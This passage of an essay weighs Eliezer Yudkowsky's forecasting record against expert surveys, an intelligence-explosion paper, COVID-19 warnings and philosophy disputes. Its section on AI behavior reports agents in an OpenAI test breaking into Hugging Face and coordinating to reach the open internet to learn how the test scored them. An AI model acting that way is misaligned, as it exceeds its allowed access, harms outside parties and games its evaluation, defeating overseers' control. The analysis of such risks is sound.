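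Garfinkel later posted corrections. He conceded that he had hardly defended his main claim, because he had not weighed the failures against Yudkowsky's years of study and early insights. He also acknowledged that he should have explained how he chose the examples. He had read old papers and mailing lists, formed a poor impression of the record, and written down the cases that came to mind. He said he would now qualify or drop the coherence example. He stood by his conclusion that Yudkowsky tends toward dramatic and overconfident predictions, and added that "one way to be early is to simply be excessively confident". On this view, reaching a correct conclusion first may be only weak evidence of good judgment.

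### How expert opinion on AI moved

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatories agreed in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like reducing the risk of pandemics and nuclear war. Hardly any prominent AI researcher would have signed such a statement when Goertzel wrote about the "Scary Idea" in 2010. But the statement gives no probability, so both Yudkowsky and someone who thinks the risk is 1 percent could sign it.

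Surveys provide numbers. AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace co-founded, has asked researchers since 2016 when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports the year by which each survey gave this an even chance:

| Survey | Even chance by |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
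| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 2042 |

The date moved earlier every time. By Cowen and Hanson's test for honest disagreement, this seems awkward for the experts, since people who use all their information shouldn't revise their estimates in a predictable direction. But three moves are too few to establish a pattern, because all three would be toward earlier dates one time in eight by chance. The answers also depend heavily on the wording. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098, 56 years later than for the nearly equivalent question about tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may also attract researchers who expect a lot from their field.

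The same surveys asked about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2024, but the average barely moved. It was 16.2 percent in 2023, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), and 18.3 percent in 2024. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when only a small share of them change their minds.

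About a tenth of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. Such an effect can be large. When the organizers of a public event on the subject at Harvard asked their audience a nearly identical question beforehand, the average answer was 50.5 percent. On the other hand, Portfolio notes that the survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, since these companies publish less than before.

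Other surveys are easy to mistake for evidence about extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophic results by 2030, but a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. A researcher could favor this because of unemployment or cyberattacks, yet expect humanity to survive even if the work continued.

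The 2024 survey was already old when AI Impacts published it in September 2026. By then some researchers at the AI companies were giving estimates much higher than its median. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three of them. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't agree to slow down. Averaging these estimates would make little sense because they cover different periods and assume different things. All three chose to speak publicly, so they may be more worried than their colleagues.

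### Do the experts accept the original argument?

On 28 September 2026, more than 20 authors published a paper on what would happen if AI took over the work of improving AI. They included Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarizes the paper's argument that companies could run many copies of an AI researcher at once, adding the equivalent of millions of people to a field that now employs thousands. The copies would help build better successors, which would speed up the work again. The authors warned that humans might permanently lose control of the resulting systems.

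Yudkowsky had been warning about AI that improves itself for more than twenty years, and in this respect many experts have moved toward him. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers’ Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But the idea of such a feedback loop wasn't originally Yudkowsky's. The mathematician I. J. Good had described it in 1965. The parts that Yudkowsky added in 2008 differ a good deal from the new paper:

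| | Yudkowsky, 2008 | The September 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Who would do it | A small team with new insights | The leading AI companies |
| Computing power | Little needed | A shortage might prevent it |
| Signs beforehand | Few | AI already does part of the research |
| Speed | Perhaps days | Years of progress in months or less |
| Outcome | Extinction, unless the builders take great care | Great benefits as well as extreme risks |

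The clearest difference from 2008 is the evidence available beforehand. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI systems did 26 percent of its research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. Doing 26 percent of the work isn't the same as producing 26 percent of the progress, but Yudkowsky had no such measurements in 2008.

The authors are also less certain than he was. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports that they consider an intelligence explosion far from certain, since a lack of computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent it. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long dismissed fears of human extinction from AI. He took no part in the paper, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați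 că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*.

Slow training runs matter for a mathematical reason. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studied how long an AI would need to go once around the loop and produce its successor. If each generation takes half as long as the one before, starting at 12 months, the total is

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

so in theory an unlimited number of generations would fit into two years. If every generation takes 12 months, ten of them take ten years, however large each improvement is. Ord shows that growth can only run off to infinity in a limited time if the time per generation falls rapidly toward zero, and that this is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Growth could still be faster than exponential without meeting this condition. His result therefore counts against the most sudden version of Yudkowsky's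 scenario, but an AI that improved dramatically every few months could be dangerous enough.

Some experts came to share the concern while rejecting the version in which AI advances suddenly. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had long expected gradual progress and disagreed with Yudkowsky about it at length. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he said in September 2026 that he now saw a "meaningful risk" that people would soon lose control of AI irreversibly. His change of mind is evidence for the conclusion, but it doesn't support an argument that depends on a sudden leap.

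The experts' opinions are also not independent of the early warnings. Yudkowsky and Bostrom spent years trying to persuade people in AI, and some of those people founded companies or became safety researchers as a result. Expert agreement is also only a proxy for whether a prediction was right. Yudkowsky's claim that advanced AI will probably kill everyone has not come true or failed, so it can't yet count for or against his record.

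### Which predictions about AI's behavior came true?

Yudkowsky and others also made predictions that don't depend on the world ending. They expected that an AI with an ordinary goal might evade its controls or seize resources, because these steps help with almost any goal. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the researchers running it knowing. Hundreds of the AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet, according to *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. In August METR, an organization that tests AI systems, judged in its *Brief independent investigation* that the agents had carried out the attack mainly to find out how the test scored them.

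This fits the prediction well. Nobody had asked the agents to attack a company, and they did it in pursuit of a goal as ordinary as a test score. However, people noticed the attack, investigated it and changed their safeguards. The early warnings often described an AI that would behave well until it was too powerful to stop. The agents of 2026 misbehaved while people could still respond, so developers have had some of the chance to learn from errors that Bostrom thought an existential risk would not allow. A more capable system might hide its intentions better, and the incident doesn't show whether it would.

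Olson also mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had done things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused harm. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how often the models behaved well. For example, 50,000 incidents would be 1 percent of 5 million tasks, but only 1 in 100,000 of 5 billion tasks. A prediction that such behavior would occur has come true at either rate, but a prediction that it would be typical of capable AI has not come true if the rate is the lower one.

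Yudkowsky complained on Econlib (2016), an economics site, that people trying to build general AI put less effort into finding what might go wrong than engineers put into checking an ordinary bridge. The Hugging Face attack, which began in a test OpenAI was running, gives this complaint some support. But he also wrote that one would search in vain for such diligence, and by 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let independent evaluators examine their models.

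People still dispute whether one prediction failed. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that the early writers had expected it to be very hard to make an AI that could tell which outcomes people would want. Language models do this fairly well. A model asked to solve a math problem can explain why the user wouldn't want it to turn the solar system into a computer. Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the difficulty was in making it act on them. Both sides quote the same old essays, so they disagree partly about what he originally predicted. He could have prevented this dispute by stating in advance what an AI would still be unable to do by a given date.

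### The early weeks of COVID-19

The pandemic tested people's judgment much faster. In February 2020, writers on LessWrong and related blogs told readers to buy supplies and prepare to stay at home. "Seeing the Smoke", a post published by the blogger Jacob Falkovich on 27 February, argued that many people were failing to prepare because they didn't want to look silly by worrying before everyone else did. The World Health Organization had declared an international emergency on 30 January but did not call the outbreak a pandemic until 11 March. On 29 February the US Surgeon General told the public to stop buying masks, saying they were not effective at preventing ordinary people from catching the virus. Five weeks later, American officials recommended cloth masks for the public.

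The bloggers do well in this comparison, but experts had given similar warnings. On 25 February Nancy Messonnier of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said the virus would spread in the country and might severely disrupt daily life. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch said that month that 40 to 70 percent of people might catch it. So the bloggers mostly sided with the more worried specialists against calmer officials, an approach Yudkowsky had described as the easiest way for an amateur to succeed.

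Practiced forecasters did worse. On 20 February, a group with excellent records gave only a 3 percent chance that there would be more than 200,000 cases a month later, and there were. Discussing this in April, Scott Alexander argued that even a 10 percent chance of a terrible pandemic would have justified some cheap preparations, so people hadn't needed a better forecast.

The bloggers' misses get less attention. One of the best-known tips in LessWrong's thread of practical advice was to cover door handles and other surfaces with copper tape, because the virus dies faster on copper. Scientists later found that people rarely catch the virus from surfaces. Hanson proposed giving volunteers a small dose of the virus in the hope of a milder illness, but nobody tried it on a scale that would show whether he was right. Most of the warnings also came without probabilities, so nobody can score them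 like the ten claims. A fair count would include how often the same people were alarmed by earlier outbreaks that did little harm.

### The charge of overconfidence in philosophy

In August 2023 a philosophy undergraduate writing as Omnizoid published an essay called *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong*. He focused on consciousness, decision theory and animal minds, where he thought Yudkowsky had dismissed the experts without understanding them.

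The charge about consciousness concerned zombies, imaginary beings physically identical to people but not conscious. Some philosophers think that if zombies are possible, consciousness must be something beyond the physical. Yudkowsky had written that the standard term for this position is "epiphenomenalism", the view that consciousness has no effect on the physical world. Omnizoid pointed out that the usual term is non-physicalism. The encyclopedia article Yudkowsky had recommended to his readers even says that people who believe zombies are possible can also believe that consciousness affects our bodies in the actual world.

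Yudkowsky replied in the comments that a zombie has all the physical causes of a person's behavior, including whatever makes her talk about her own consciousness. If the zombie says the same things without being conscious, he argued, then consciousness can't be what causes a person to say them. He meant that philosophers are confused about what the thought experiment shows, not that they openly accept this conclusion. Omnizoid answered that even if a good argument showed that these philosophers should be epiphenomenalists, "epiphenomenalism" still wouldn't be the standard name for their view. Omnizoid was right about this, and it is the easiest of his charges to verify, because readers can look up what the philosophers call themselves.

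A reader with a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness thought Omnizoid was mostly right but too harsh. Many philosophers think the possibility of zombies leads to epiphenomenalism when combined with some plausible assumptions, so an outsider could easily make Yudkowsky's mistake.

This reader also defended Yudkowsky's work on decision theory. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares had proposed that an agent should choose as if it were deciding for every system that reasons the same way. Omnizoid cited a severe critique by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who had reviewed their paper for a journal. But Schwarz had thought the paper might be publishable after revisions, which the reader called an exceptional achievement for someone with no formal training in philosophy. Soares and a philosophy professor later defended the theory in the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the best journals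 in the field. Philosophers evidently consider the theory worth discussing, although few accept it.

Yudkowsky also believes that most animals, including pigs and chickens, are not conscious. The reader called this an extreme minority view but said it has had some expert support. The philosopher Peter Carruthers defended it on the grounds that animals can't think about their own thoughts, and changed his mind only recently. Daniel Dennett once seemed to hold a similar view, but later said without hesitation that chickens and octopuses are conscious.

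Another commenter objected that three examples can't show that someone is "frequently" wrong, especially when a critic has picked them from a long career. Someone replied that these are among the subjects Yudkowsky is best known for. Apart from the point about terminology, the examples are unsettled disputes, so Omnizoid was mainly counting disagreements with specialists. But a person can be overconfident about an open question if the arguments don't justify their certainty. The reader who had corrected Omnizoid most carefully still thought Yudkowsky far too confident on all three subjects, and added that many professional philosophers are too.
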